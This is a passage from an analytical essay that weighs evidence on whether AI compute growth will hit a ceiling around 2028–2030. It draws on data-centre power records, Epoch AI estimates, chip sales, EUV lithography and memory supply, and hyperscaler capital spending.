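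For Colossus 2 in Memphis, which belongs to xAI's successor SpaceXAI, outside estimates can be compared more fully with the company's own figures. SemiAnalysis' *xAI's Colossus 2* counted 119 chillers there in August 2025, enough to cool roughly 200 MW. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* counted 121 in September and reached the same figure. The company later reported in its stock-market filing a first cluster of about 110,000 processors using 210 MW. Adding networking and other equipment brings the IT power to 239 MW.

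A site's computing capacity is harder to estimate than its power. Researchers can calculate capacity directly, in H100-equivalents, if they know which chips the site has and how many. Usually they know only the power and have to infer the chips from what the owner was buying about three months earlier.

Epoch AI expects 80 per cent of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, and 80 per cent of its dates to be within six months. At the recent pace, a factor of 1.4 is about five months of growth. Some mistakes are larger. Epoch AI at first put a single Microsoft building at 1.5 GW because it mistook one type of cooling equipment for another. Amazon's standard buildings can hold tens of thousands of AI chips without any obvious outdoor fans. In June 2026 Epoch AI listed Meta's Prometheus site as a recent record-holder with 760,000 H100-equivalents, but by late November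 it was no longer among Epoch AI's five largest sites, the smallest of which had 637,000.

The database is also incomplete. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts its September 2026 coverage at 44 per cent of the world's AI compute, across 86 sites. By 3 December Epoch AI put the share at 46 per cent, with a 90 per cent range of 30 to 79. An estimate for the end of March was 26 per cent. Adding up the tracked sites would exaggerate growth, because much of the increase comes from finding data centres that already existed. The record for the largest site is more reliable, because researchers have searched hardest for the biggest ones.

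### Records since 2024

| Date | Record site | IT power |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Google, Papillion | 237 MW |
| February 2025 | xAI, Colossus 1 | 278 MW |
| June 2025 | Amazon for Anthropic, New Carlisle | 398 MW |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle | 626 MW |
| March 2026 | New Carlisle | 910 MW |
| June 2026 | Colossus 2 | 946 MW |
| November 2026 | New Carlisle | 1,037 MW |

Epoch AI fitted a trend to the six records up to June 2026 and found that the largest site's IT power had doubled every ten months, or grown 2.3-fold a year. It estimates that the record for computing capacity has grown faster, doubling every seven months since August 2024, or growing 3.3-fold a year. Dividing 3.3 by 2.3 gives a yearly gain of about 40 per cent in computing per watt, which matches the improvement Epoch AI finds in leading AI chips.

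Both trends are imprecise. When Epoch AI randomly varied the sizes and dates of the power records within their likely errors, the yearly growth rate ranged from 1.5-fold to 2.9-fold. A similar exercise for computing capacity gave 2.3-fold to 5.1-fold.

The November ranking in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts New Carlisle first, Colossus 2 second at 946 MW and OpenAI's Stargate site at Abilene, Texas, third at 824 MW. San Diego uses about 800 MW on average. Colossus 2 has the most computing capacity, at 1.1 million H100-equivalents, followed by Abilene with just over a million, while New Carlisle has 818,000, according to Epoch AI. Under the assumptions used earlier for New Carlisle, in 100 days Colossus 2 could complete a training run nearly eight times the size of Grok 4's.

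### Plans for 2028 and projections for 2030

The largest site planned for 2028 is Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, at 2,263 MW. Is that on trend? The record stood at about 950 MW in mid-2026. Two years contain 2.4 doublings of ten months each, so the trend implies

950 MW × 2^2.4 ≈ 5,000 MW

by mid-2028, a little over twice the largest published plan. Epoch AI reaches much the same result from its fitted line. The records it expects up to early 2027 roughly follow the trend, but the three it dates to 2028 have only about half the predicted power.

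In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Pilz, Sanders and colleagues studied about 500 systems built since 2019 and found that the power needs of the leading ones had doubled every year. They projected that, if the trend continues, the leading system will need 9 GW in June 2030.

| Middle of year | Ten-month doubling from 950 MW | Pilz and colleagues' projection | Largest site, actual or planned |
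|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 0.95 GW | 0.6 GW | 0.95 GW |
| 2027 | 2.2 GW | 1 GW | 1.5 GW |
| 2028 | 5 GW | 2 GW | 2.3 GW |
| 2029 | 11.5 GW | 5 GW | Nothing larger tracked |
| 2030 | 26 GW | 9 GW | Nothing larger tracked |

Fairwater Wisconsin would be slightly ahead of Pilz and colleagues' path. If the ten-month trend continued, a single site would reach 26 GW in 2030, far more than any of these forecasters expects. Growth has to fall below that trend before 2030 even if AI developers build everything the optimists predict, so such a slowdown would be little evidence for the ceiling premise.

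Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a US research body, project that the largest single training run will draw 4 to 16 GW by 2030. They start from the growth of training compute and allow for more efficient chips and longer runs:

power growth = compute growth ÷ (efficiency growth × run-length growth)

If compute grows 4.5-fold a year, efficiency 1.4-fold and run length 1.15-fold, power demand grows about 2.8-fold a year. The projected range is 2.2-fold to 2.9-fold, starting from runs that already exceeded 100 MW. The projection covers demand and does not include a detailed model of whether anyone could supply the electricity.

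In its 2024 study, Epoch AI concluded that a single campus could probably get 1 to 5 GW by 2030, enough for a training run of 10²⁸ to 3×10²⁹ FLOP, and that sites linked across the United States could provide 2 to 45 GW. To estimate demand, it started with the 27 MW that Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B. A run of 2×10²⁹ FLOP would take about 5,000 times as much compute. Chips four times as efficient, a switch to 8-bit arithmetic and runs three times as long would together cut the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 6 GW.

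That estimate depends heavily on the length of the run. It assumes about 216 days, whereas Meta's run took 72. If leading runs stay at around two months, the same calculation gives roughly 20 GW, which is above the top of EPRI and Epoch AI's range and four times the 2024 study's upper estimate of the power one campus could get. A run of 2×10²⁹ FLOP in 2030 would therefore have to be unusually long or spread over several sites.

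### Slowdown, unseen projects or linked sites

Growth in the size of single sites may be slowing. Epoch AI fitted separate growth rates to past and planned records and found 2.3-fold a year for past records and 1.5-fold for planned ones, a doubling about every twenty months. If growth continued at 1.5-fold from Fairwater Wisconsin's planned size, the largest site would reach about 5 GW in mid-2030, still within the range for the largest training run. Epoch AI treats the slower rate as weak evidence at most, because it comes from five sites that haven't yet reached their planned size.

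Projects that Epoch AI does not yet list could fill some of the gap. It adds a planned site only once construction has started and the project has a significant chance of completion, so in practice its data extend only two or three years ahead. Colossus 2 went from land clearing to 946 MW in under sixteen months, so construction of a gigawatt site that opens in mid-2028 might not start until 2027.

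A hidden 5 GW site is much less likely. No developer has built anything close to that size in two years, and a project due in mid-2028 would already have cleared a very large area of land. Such a site could be outside the United States, where coverage is thinner, but the Chinese data centres that researchers have found are far smaller. Huawei's site at Horinger has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI. Unseen projects are a good reason to distrust the blank rows for 2029 and 2030, but they are unlikely to explain the whole shortfall in 2028.

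Developers may also have less need for one enormous site, because they can split training across several. Each site processes part of a batch of data, and the sites then exchange their updates to the model before starting the next batch. Signal travel time limits this less than the amount of data the links can carry. Epoch AI calculated that even an 11,000 km fibre loop would add only about a tenth of a second per batch. With one top-end 2024 network switch at each site, exchanging the updates for a model of 16 trillion parameters would take about five seconds, and the largest run possible in 300 days would be 3×10²⁸ FLOP. With many switches working in parallel and the improvements expected by 2030, the limit rises to between 3×10²⁹ and 2×10³¹ FLOP.

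Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* finds a more ambitious design technically feasible. In this design, a 10 GW training run uses spare capacity at 23 existing gas plants, with data centres built beside them and linked by 4,800 km of fibre. Developers have already started to distribute training. Pilz and colleagues cite reports that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several supercomputers. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* lists the 636 MW Atlanta site and Fairwater Wisconsin as parts of the same project, Microsoft AI WAN, a name that suggests a wide-area network between them.

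Even together, the two Fairwater sites would have only 2.9 GW in 2028. To show that linking sites explains the gap, Microsoft or another developer would need to connect about 5 GW across its sites by then. Until someone reports a training run on that scale, the simplest explanation is that growth in 2025 and early 2026 was unusually fast, and that the plans for 2028 return to the older pace of one doubling a year.

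The world's total compute could grow rapidly under any of these explanations. Colossus 2 has only about 5 per cent as much computing capacity as all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025. Developers could triple the world's stock by building more sites, even if none were larger than today's.

### From announcement to working power

Mytton (2026), in *AI data center energy in 2026*, warns against treating an announcement as electricity consumption, because the developer still needs land, equipment, a grid connection and political permission. The record should include only energised capacity, where the computers can already draw power, and exclude projects that are announced, have contracts for power or equipment, or are under construction.

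Fairwater Wisconsin has capacity at several of these stages. According to Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin*, its first building began operating in April 2026 with 369 MW. A second, whose shell was almost complete in May, should bring the total to 737 MW in February 2027. The remaining nine buildings make up two-thirds of the planned power, and contractors were still levelling the ground for them in May. Their completion date of May 2028 is based on an assumed average build time of two years. Microsoft's schedule gives this date some support, since the company expects to finish a second facility beside the first in 2028, according to w.media's *Microsoft’s US$ 3.3 billion Wisconsin data center goes live ahead of schedule*. The regional grid operator had planned for 1,480 MW of Microsoft demand in the area in 2026, four times the IT power operating there.

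The table compares the five largest planned sites with what was operating at each by late 2026.

| Site | Operating | Planned | Expected completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairwater Wisconsin | 369 MW | 2,263 MW | 2028 |
| New Carlisle | 1,037 MW | 1,925 MW | 2028 |
| Stargate New Mexico | None | 1,750 MW | 2028 |
| Meta Hyperion | None | 1,632 MW | 2028 |
| Colossus 2 | 946 MW | 1,531 MW | 2027 |

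About a quarter of the planned 9.1 GW was energised. OpenAI's Stargate programme was further from completion. Of the eight sites Epoch AI was tracking in June 2026, only Abilene had any computing capacity in operation.

Data-centre plans tend to slip, though so far by months rather than years. In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* named five sites that would probably pass 1 GW of total facility power by July 2026. Three had done so by early November 2026, based on Epoch AI's usual allowances for cooling. New Carlisle was about two months late and Colossus 2 about four, while Abilene passed 1 GW between late May and early November. Prometheus had not reached 1 GW, and neither had Microsoft's site near Atlanta, which the forecast had called borderline.

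Fairwater Wisconsin slipped further. Epoch AI's *Microsoft’s Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles* (2025) projected 3.3 GW of facility power by late 2027, but the current plan implies about 2.7 GW roughly eight months later. If the remaining buildings are delayed by another eight months, the site will reach full size in early 2029, when the ten-month trend would require about 8 GW.

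Company statements can be less accurate than outside forecasts. In January 2026 Elon Musk said that Colossus 2 had reached 1 GW. 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reported that satellite images showed only about 350 MW of cooling. The site had 239 MW of working IT power that month and did not approach a gigawatt until June.

Contracts for power and equipment provide firmer evidence than announcements. According to The Decoder's *SemiAnalysis says Colossus 2 puts xAI ahead of Meta and Anthropic*, xAI has claimed 1,140 MW from the project pipeline of Solaris Energy Infrastructure, a turbine supplier that expects to have more than 1.1 GW of turbine capacity running by the second quarter of 2027. A contract can still fail to deliver the agreed power. When Amazon arranged to take up to 960 MW from a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, two utilities sought to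 limit the supply to 300 MW, arguing that Amazon would avoid its share of grid costs.

Local opposition also delays projects. McKinsey's *Powering AI* reports that community action led developers to postpone 4 GW of projects in the first quarter of 2026. That equals about a fifth of the total facility power at the 96 sites Epoch AI was tracking in late November. Subtracting those 4 GW from the plans above would be a mistake, because Epoch AI leaves out projects that haven't started construction, and some of the postponed ones may go ahead later or elsewhere.

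Few firm commitments extend beyond 2028. The best-known plan for 2030 is a 5 GW campus that Microsoft and OpenAI were reportedly considering in 2024, but such a report is weaker evidence than a signed contract. The most useful early signs of new capacity in 2029 and 2030 will be turbine orders, grid-connection agreements and cleared land during 2027 and 2028.

### Whether US electricity is a binding limit

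Pilz and colleagues think power will probably be the main constraint on the leading supercomputers. They consider a 2 GW system feasible in 2028, but a 9 GW system in 2030 would need the output of about nine nuclear reactors and face severe problems with permits and equipment. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, argued that staying at the forefront of AI would probably require 5 GW clusters within five years, and thought it unclear whether the US could build them fast enough.

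The main difficulty is getting several gigawatts to one place on time, not national supply. US data centres used about 4.4 per cent of the country's electricity in 2023 and may use 6.7 to 12 per cent by 2028, according to eWeek's *AI Data Center Power Demand Is Testing the Grid* (2026). In its 2024 study, Epoch AI reported that new transmission lines typically take about ten years, new power plants had recently waited an average of five years to connect to the grid, and transformers could take up to two years to arrive. The head of NextEra, the largest US utility company, said there were suitable sites for a 1 GW data centre but it would be hard to find one for 5 GW.

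The opposing case is that developers can afford to build their own power plants instead of relying on the grid. Gas and solar plants take under two years to build. Epoch AI estimated that paying for all their own gas plants would raise developers' hardware costs by about 20 per cent at 2024 prices, or 40 per cent by 2030 as chips became cheaper. The United States also added a net 250 GW of gas capacity between 2000 and 2010.

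xAI has shown how this works in practice. It ran Colossus 1 partly on temporary gas turbines, of which aerial photographs showed 35 at the peak although the original permit covered 15. According to Cleanview, which follows energy and data-centre projects, the company began removing them after two substations had brought 300 MW from the grid. For Colossus 2, it bought a former power plant across the state line in Mississippi, where regulators provisionally let it run turbines for up to twelve months without a full permit. This is quick, but it depends on obliging regulators and on turbine makers having machines to sell.

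Evidence since 2024 suggests that power is a smaller obstacle than it seemed. Epoch AI used utilities' forecasts to estimate that all US AI data centres would have about 30 GW in 2030, up from 3 GW at the end of 2023. It assumed that one company could use about a quarter of this, or 8 GW, for a single training run. But Epoch AI later calculated that by the end of 2025, running every AI chip ever sold would already have taken about 30 GW worldwide. Pilz and colleagues found that about three-quarters of AI supercomputer capacity was in the United States, so the US share would be a little over 20 GW. Either the utilities' forecasts were too low or many of those chips were waiting for electricity.

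Satellite images could help to show whether power is the limit. If it were, finished buildings with cooling equipment in place would stand idle for months, and drone or thermal images would show little heat coming from them. The coverage figures can't distinguish a growing backlog of idle chips from a failure to find new sites, because they assume that chips start work about three months after sale. Even if power caused no delays up to 2026, it could still do so later in the decade, since developers may have taken the best sites and the easiest connections first.

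The kind of shortage also matters to the scaling-window argument, because developers can add a gas plant in less than half the time a new chip factory takes. If power alone held back compute in 2028, developers could restore much of the growth by 2030, provided they could get turbines and permits. The power shortage would then delay the end of the window, but it would not prove that growth had reached a lasting ceiling.

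### A test that ends in early 2028

In June 2026 Epoch AI forecast that no data centre would have much more computing capacity than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. The record for capacity would then return to trend by early 2028, as the developer QTS's site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, reached 3.5 million H100-equivalents and Meta's Hyperion reached 3.7 million.

Colossus 2's own growth complicates the first part of the forecast. By August, Epoch AI expected the site to grow from 1.1 million H100-equivalents to 1.8 million in February 2027. The forecast is worth scoring only if it refers to other sites outgrowing Colossus 2's mid-2026 capacity. If none does so in the spring or summer of 2027, that would be consistent with the forecast and shouldn't count as evidence that compute has reached a ceiling.

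"Return to trend" also needs a numerical definition. Extending the seven-month doubling from August 2024 gives about 5.2 million H100-equivalents in January 2028, so Hyperion would be roughly 30 per cent short. Given the errors in the estimates, that is close enough to count as a return to trend. But by May 2028 the trend reaches about 8 million, and the current plan for Fairwater Wisconsin is 4.5 million. If every site opens on time, the record will have doubled about every eleven months between June 2026 and May 2028. Part of this slowing arises because Colossus 2 was about a third above the trend when it took the record. Starting from the trend line instead gives a doubling time of between nine and ten months.

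Since dates can be wrong by six months, the end of June 2028 would be a fair time to judge the forecast. A site with at least 3.5 million H100-equivalents by then would confirm it. If no site had passed 2.5 million, the record would have taken more than twenty months to double, which is clearly within the range for a taper. Forecasters would then need to compare the record with each company's total compute and with the number of chips sold to check whether developers had moved their growth to linked sites.

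## Chip sales and the limits of chip manufacturing

Sales figures count chips wherever their owners install them, so they capture growth that moves from one giant site to several linked ones, as well as chips in data centres that researchers haven't found. If manufacturing limits compute as the scaling-window argument predicts, growth in the computing power sold each year should fall from about 2.5-fold to about 1.5-fold around 2029.

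### From revenue to H100-equivalents

Chip companies rarely publish how many AI chips they sell. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* therefore works back from company accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports. For Nvidia, the largest seller, the calculation for each type of chip is

H100-equivalents = (revenue ÷ average price) × (chip's speed ÷ H100's speed)

Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Both speeds are peak 8-bit rates from the specification sheets.

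Nvidia reports its revenue from AI computing products every quarter, and its executives' comments on the results show roughly how much of it comes from each generation of chip. Google designs its own chips and buys them through Broadcom, so Epoch AI starts from Broadcom's revenue and estimates what each chip costs to make. The figures for Amazon's chips are the least certain.

There has been one good check on Epoch AI's model of chip sales. Nvidia's chief executive said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation, excluding sales to China. Epoch AI had used its model to estimate 4.3 million and 2.5 million. Most of the model's 90 per cent ranges run from about two-thirds of the central estimate to 1.5 times it. Growth rates should be more reliable than totals, because an error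 of the same percentage every year doesn't affect them.

These figures also include delivered chips that may not be running yet. Buyers had received about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but Epoch AI estimates that only 16 million were operating if installation takes one quarter, or 12 million if it takes two. The totals also include retired chips, which matters little while sales are growing fast but would matter more if sales levelled off.

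A bigger problem is that peak speed leaves out memory and the links between chips, which strongly affect how fast a model runs. A November 2026 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *AI chips* found that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while capacity measured in H100-equivalents had grown 2.6-fold. Slower growth in H100-equivalents could therefore exaggerate the slowdown in what the chips can do.

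### Why Epoch AI has published both 3.3-fold and 2.5-fold

In October 2026 Epoch AI found that the computing power sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In 2023, when Nvidia began selling H100s in large numbers after the release of ChatGPT, it grew about sixfold. Growth has shown signs of slowing further since 2024, but they aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had recorded no sales of its next generation, Rubin, by the end of its July quarter.

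In January 2026, Luke Emberson of Epoch AI had reported growth of 3.3-fold a year. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), a summary of that finding, gives a 90 per cent range of 2.7 to 4.1, which excludes the October figure. The two estimates measure the same thing over different periods. The January trend started in 2022, so it included the 2023 surge. One year of sixfold growth followed by two years of 2.5-fold growth gives an average of

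(6 × 2.5 × 2.5)^(1/3) ≈ 3.3

The drop from 3.3 to 2.5 is therefore no sign that growth slowed during 2026.

Both figures describe new sales. The total stock grew faster in 2025, roughly tripling while new sales grew 2.7-fold, because it was still small compared with what buyers were adding. The more recent estimate of 2.6-fold growth suggests that the two rates are converging. If sales slow, growth in the stock will fall more gradually.

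Sales also vary a lot from quarter to quarter, so annual totals are a safer guide than any single quarter. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, the number of Google chips Broadcom shipped rose by about 65 per cent, and their total computing power doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents. That is more than OpenAI was using for all purposes at the end of 2025.

### How AI outgrew the rest of the chip industry

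Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes all of the world's leading AI chips, which it cuts from discs of silicon called wafers. Until recently, phone chips used most of its advanced capacity, so AI companies could get many more wafers without TSMC greatly increasing production. In an article for 80,000 Hours, Todd estimates that AI chips now use about half of that capacity.

How long could the other half last? Suppose the computing power sold keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, each wafer yields 30 per cent more computing power every year, and TSMC expands its advanced output by 20 per cent a year. AI's share of the wafers would then have to grow by

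2.5 ÷ (1.3 × 1.2) ≈ 1.6 times a year

and would reach 100 per cent in about eighteen months, in the spring of 2028. If TSMC expanded by 40 per cent a year instead, the slack would last until around the end of 2028.

AI chips probably won't take up all wafer production. Dylan Patel, founder of the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, said in a March 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast that TSMC prefers to give capacity to makers of ordinary processors because it expects steadier demand from them. He said that when Google asked for more chips in late 2025, TSMC replied that it was sold out but could perhaps find another 5 to 10 per cent for 2026.

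Once AI chips have taken as much manufacturing capacity as they can from other products, AI chip production can grow only as fast as companies build and equip factories. Patel expects the main constraint to be factory space in 2026 and 2027, and lithography machines by 2028 or 2029.

### The lithography limit

Lithography machines print circuit patterns on wafers with light. The most advanced chips need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and the Dutch company ASML makes all the EUV machines that chip factories use. Patel estimates that ASML can make about 70 machines a year now, 80 in 2027 and a little over 100 by the end of the decade.

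To convert machines into computing capacity, he starts with a gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin chips. These need about 55,000 wafers made with TSMC's 3-nanometre process, and each wafer goes through an EUV machine about 20 times, for a total of 1.1 million passes. Other logic chips and memory bring the total to about 2 million. One machine handles about 75 wafers an hour and runs 90 per cent of the time, so in a year it completes

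75 × 0.9 × 8,760 ≈ 590,000 passes

Making a gigawatt of chips therefore takes about three and a half machines a full year. Chip makers already have 250 to 300 machines, and Patel expects them to have about 700 by the end of the decade. If all 700 made AI chips, they could produce 200 GW of chips a year.

Patel puts new data-centre capacity in the United States at about 20 GW in 2026. If the country takes 72 per cent of the world's AI compute, the share Epoch AI estimates it has received since 2022, the world is adding roughly 28 GW. Annual additions would have to grow about 1.6-fold a year to reach the 200 GW ceiling in four years. With a 40 per cent yearly gain in computing per watt, computing power sold could grow about 2.3-fold a year until 2030, or about 1.9-fold if AI got only half of the machines' time.

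So the number of EUV machines doesn't by itself imply a sharp slowdown in 2029. The slowdown comes sooner if AI chips are confined to TSMC's newest production lines, or if something else runs short. Europe 2031 makes a similar calculation, and estimates that half of the world's EUV capacity could produce 390 to 430 GW of AI chips between 2026 and 2031, slightly more than the roughly 370 GW it expects the world to have by then. It gives memory and chip packaging as further reasons actual output will be well below the theoretical maximum.

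ASML could also expand faster than Patel expects. The three and a half machines needed to make the chips for a one-gigawatt data centre cost about $1.2 billion, while the data centre itself costs about $50 billion, so doubling the price of the machines would add less than 3 per cent to the total. With so much money at stake, buyers could offer to pay for new capacity in advance.

Patel thinks the obstacle is time. ASML depends on Carl Zeiss for the roughly 18 extremely precise mirrors in each machine, and Patel guesses that fewer than a thousand people there do this work. ASML's wider supply chain has more than ten thousand suppliers, and most have not planned for anything like the demand that AI developers expect. The industry got around earlier shortages of packaging and power, but Patel considers those much simpler to supply.

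Older factories would help less than their size suggests. They could make AI chips with 7-nanometre processes and no EUV machines, but each chip would be less powerful, so a model would need to run on more chips and spend more time passing data between them. Patel says Blackwell chips run some models about 20 times as fast as Hopper chips at a typical serving speed, although they do arithmetic only two or three times as fast. He thinks China may have working EUV machines by 2030, but not in large numbers.

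### The memory limit

The memory shortage has already begun. A March 2026 item in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* found that packaging and high-bandwidth memory (stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor) limited AI chip production in 2025, while the supply of processor dies did not. Patel estimates that a gigawatt of Rubin chips needs 170,000 memory wafers, nearly three times the number of processor wafers.

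Memory makers lost money in 2023 and stopped building factories. They began again only after prices rose, and Patel doesn't expect much new factory space until late 2027 or 2028. Until then, extra memory for AI has to come from the supply for other products. Consumer devices still account for more than half of demand, so some can be diverted, but a wafer of high-bandwidth memory holds only a quarter to a third as many bits as a wafer of ordinary memory. Patel projects that smartphone sales could fall from about 1.1 billion a year to 500 or 600 million in 2027 as memory becomes more expensive.

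AI chips can't easily switch from high-bandwidth memory to ordinary memory. A stack of high-bandwidth memory moves about 2.5 terabytes of data a second, at least 20 times as much as ordinary memory connected along the same length of the chip's edge. With ordinary memory, much of the processor would be idle until data arrived. A new design that stacks memory cells vertically would yield many more bits from each pass through an EUV machine, but manufacturers don't plan to introduce it until the end of the decade or later.

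If growth in chip sales dips in 2027 because memory chips are in short supply and recovers in 2028 when the new factories open, the dip will be weak evidence of a lasting limit on chip manufacturing.

### Where the 1.5-fold estimate comes from

Todd's figure for 2029 onwards combines two growth rates. Chip production grows by 20 per cent a year and chips become 30 per cent more efficient:

1.2 × 1.3 = 1.56

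Todd attributes the figure to Patel's interview and says it agrees with *AI 2040*, a forecast by the AI Futures Project. *Europe 2031* also uses Patel's count of machines and follows the AI Futures Project's expectation of a slowdown. These forecasts are closely connected, so their agreement adds little evidence for any of them. Patel's numbers are an analyst's estimates, and binding orders or capacity plans from ASML, TSMC and the memory makers would be stronger evidence.

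The 20 per cent follows from Patel's machine count if chip makers had 275 EUV machines at the start of 2026 and deliveries rise steadily from 70 a year to just over 100.

| Year | Machines at start | Added | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 275 | 70 | 25% |
| 2027 | 345 | 80 | 23% |
| 2028 | 425 | 90 | 21% |
| 2029 | 515 | 95 | 18% |
| 2030 | 610 | 100 | 16% |

This assumes that machines don't get faster, a simplification Patel makes deliberately. He says the machines' capabilities have more than doubled since the first ones, and that suppliers plan to raise the power of the light source from 500 to 1,000 watts. If the average machine processed 10 per cent more wafers each year, compute would grow about 1.7-fold instead of 1.56-fold.

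The 30 per cent is also uncertain. It matches the historical gain in computing per dollar, but if machines are the limit, the relevant figure is the gain in computing per EUV pass. Using the 40 per cent gain in computing per watt instead raises the estimate to about 1.7-fold, or 1.85-fold with faster machines as well. I therefore treat 1.5-fold as the low end of a range up to nearly 1.9-fold.

Even the high end would differ greatly from the forecasts of early 2025. That April, the AI Futures Project expected the world's AI compute to grow 2.25-fold a year until the end of 2027, with chip production growing by 65 per cent a year and efficiency by 35 per cent. Its forecast therefore differs from Todd's estimate mainly in how fast factories can expand.

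Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt, in *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production* (2025), concluded that a lack of skilled workers makes a cumulative capacity above 10³⁶ FLOP by 2034 unlikely. This limit is too high to help settle the argument. If the stock of compute grew 2.5-fold every year until then, running every chip continuously at full speed would produce only about 5×10³³ FLOP.

### How long leading labs can outgrow supply

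A slowdown in chip production need not slow the leading labs immediately, because they use only part of the world's compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20 to 30 per cent of the compute operating at the end of 2025. Its later figures are 1.74 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI, 1.19 million for Anthropic and 0.62 million for xAI, which together make up 22 per cent of a working stock of 16 million. Adding Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab raises the share to 38 per cent.

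The rest runs recommendation systems, smaller developers' models and many other services. Labs can take some of this capacity by outbidding its current users, and the price of renting AI chips rose by about 30 per cent in early 2026. How long this can continue depends on how much faster the labs grow than the world's stock:

years left = ln(highest possible share ÷ current share) ÷ ln(labs' growth ÷ world growth)

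OpenAI quadrupled its compute in both 2024 and 2025. It forecasts internally that it will have a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027, up from 1.9 GW in 2025. If that means 12 GW, its power would grow 2.5-fold a year and its compute about 3.5-fold. The table shows what happens if the three labs' compute grows threefold or fourfold a year from a 22 per cent share, while growth in chip sales drops from 2.5-fold to 1.5-fold in 2029.

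| End of year | Growth in yearly sales | Growth in world stock | Labs' share at fourfold growth | Labs' share at threefold growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 33% | 25% |
| 2027 | 2.5 | 2.6 | 52% | 29% |
| 2028 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 82% | 35% |
| 2029 | 1.5 | 1.9 | Impossible | 55% |
| 2030 | 1.5 | 1.7 | Impossible | 96% |
| 2031 | 1.5 | 1.6 | Impossible | Impossible |

If the three labs could realistically get at most 80 per cent, fourfold growth would reach that limit by the end of 2028, just before chip production slows. Threefold growth could continue until the autumn of 2030. If the labs start from 30 per cent, which corresponds to a two-quarter installation delay, fourfold growth could last only until the spring of 2028.

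The labs could therefore face a much sharper slowdown than the chip industry. In the fourfold case, their growth would have to fall from fourfold in 2028 to less than twofold in 2029. Someone looking only at training runs might mistake this for the abrupt stall some forecasters predict, even though factories would still be producing more chips every year. In the threefold case, the labs would hardly notice the first year and a half of the chip industry's slowdown, so their rapid growth in 2029 wouldn't be evidence against a ceiling.

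### Readings that would show a ceiling

Growth in yearly chip sales should be the earliest clear sign. In the table, sales growth falls to 1.5-fold in 2029, but the world's stock still grows slightly more than 1.7-fold in 2030. The stock would not meet the earlier test, two years of growth below 1.7-fold, until the end of 2032. Forecasters could use annual sales for 2029 and 2030 to judge this about two years sooner. Sales growth near 1.5-fold in both years would support the ceiling premise, while growth above twofold would count against Todd's estimate.

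A drop in sales could also come from weak demand, so forecasters need to know whether factories were full. AI's share of leading-edge wafers can help them tell. If sales slow while that share is above about 80 per cent, manufacturing is the likely cause. If the share is still around half and TSMC has spare capacity, demand from AI companies has weakened, which would fit the sceptics' account better.

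ASML's deliveries of EUV machines will show how much chip manufacturing can expand. Suppose that by 2030 AI has taken all the manufacturing capacity it can, and chip makers have about 610 EUV machines. For the computing power sold to keep doubling every year, ASML would have to deliver roughly 260 to 330 machines in 2030, assuming the machines get no faster. Patel expects little more than 100. Because the machines take so long to make, orders and supplier expansion in 2027 and 2028 should show whether ASML could deliver anything close to 260.

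The number of wafers that makers devote to high-bandwidth memory, and the price they get for it, would help show whether memory is limiting AI chip production. If new factories open in 2028 and memory prices stay high while AI chip sales slow, memory is probably still the limit. If prices fall while sales slow, that would suggest a shortage of something else, such as EUV machines, or weak demand.

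## Capital spending, revenue and borrowing

Chip makers add factories only if they expect customers to keep buying, so growth in compute depends on funding as well as manufacturing capacity. The largest buyers are Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, which report their capital spending every quarter. If the scaling-window argument is right, this spending may keep rising in dollars, but its percentage growth should slow each year unless AI brings in enough revenue to fund more.

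### Spending was still accelerating in late 2026

| Year | Capital spending | Change on previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $97 billion | |
| 2021 | $131 billion | +35% |
| 2022 | $159 billion | +21% |
| 2023 | $154 billion | −3% |
| 2024 | $241 billion | +56% |
| 2025 | $416 billion | +73% |
| 2026 | $777 billion | +87% |
| 2027 (forecast) | $1.1 trillion | about +40% |
| 2028–2030 (forecast) | $1.1–1.2 trillion a year | roughly flat |

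These totals for the largest cloud companies come from Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*. The 2026 figure is partly a forecast, and the later ones are analysts' consensus forecasts.

Spending dipped in 2023 and has grown by a larger percentage every year since, so the slowdown appears only in forecasts. If spending did level off at a little over $1 trillion, and chips became 30 per cent more cost-effective each year, the compute these companies buy would grow about 1.3-fold a year. That is slower than Todd expects even with chip factories at their limit. But analysts have badly underestimated this spending before. The Next Web (2026) reports that their consensus forecast for 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion by July.

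Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, compiled the third-quarter results of the four largest spenders.

| Company | Third quarter of 2026 | Change on the year | Forecast for 2026, made in January | Forecast for 2026, made in October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | +118% | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | +114% | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
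| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | about +30% | $140 billion or more | $170 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | +80% | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
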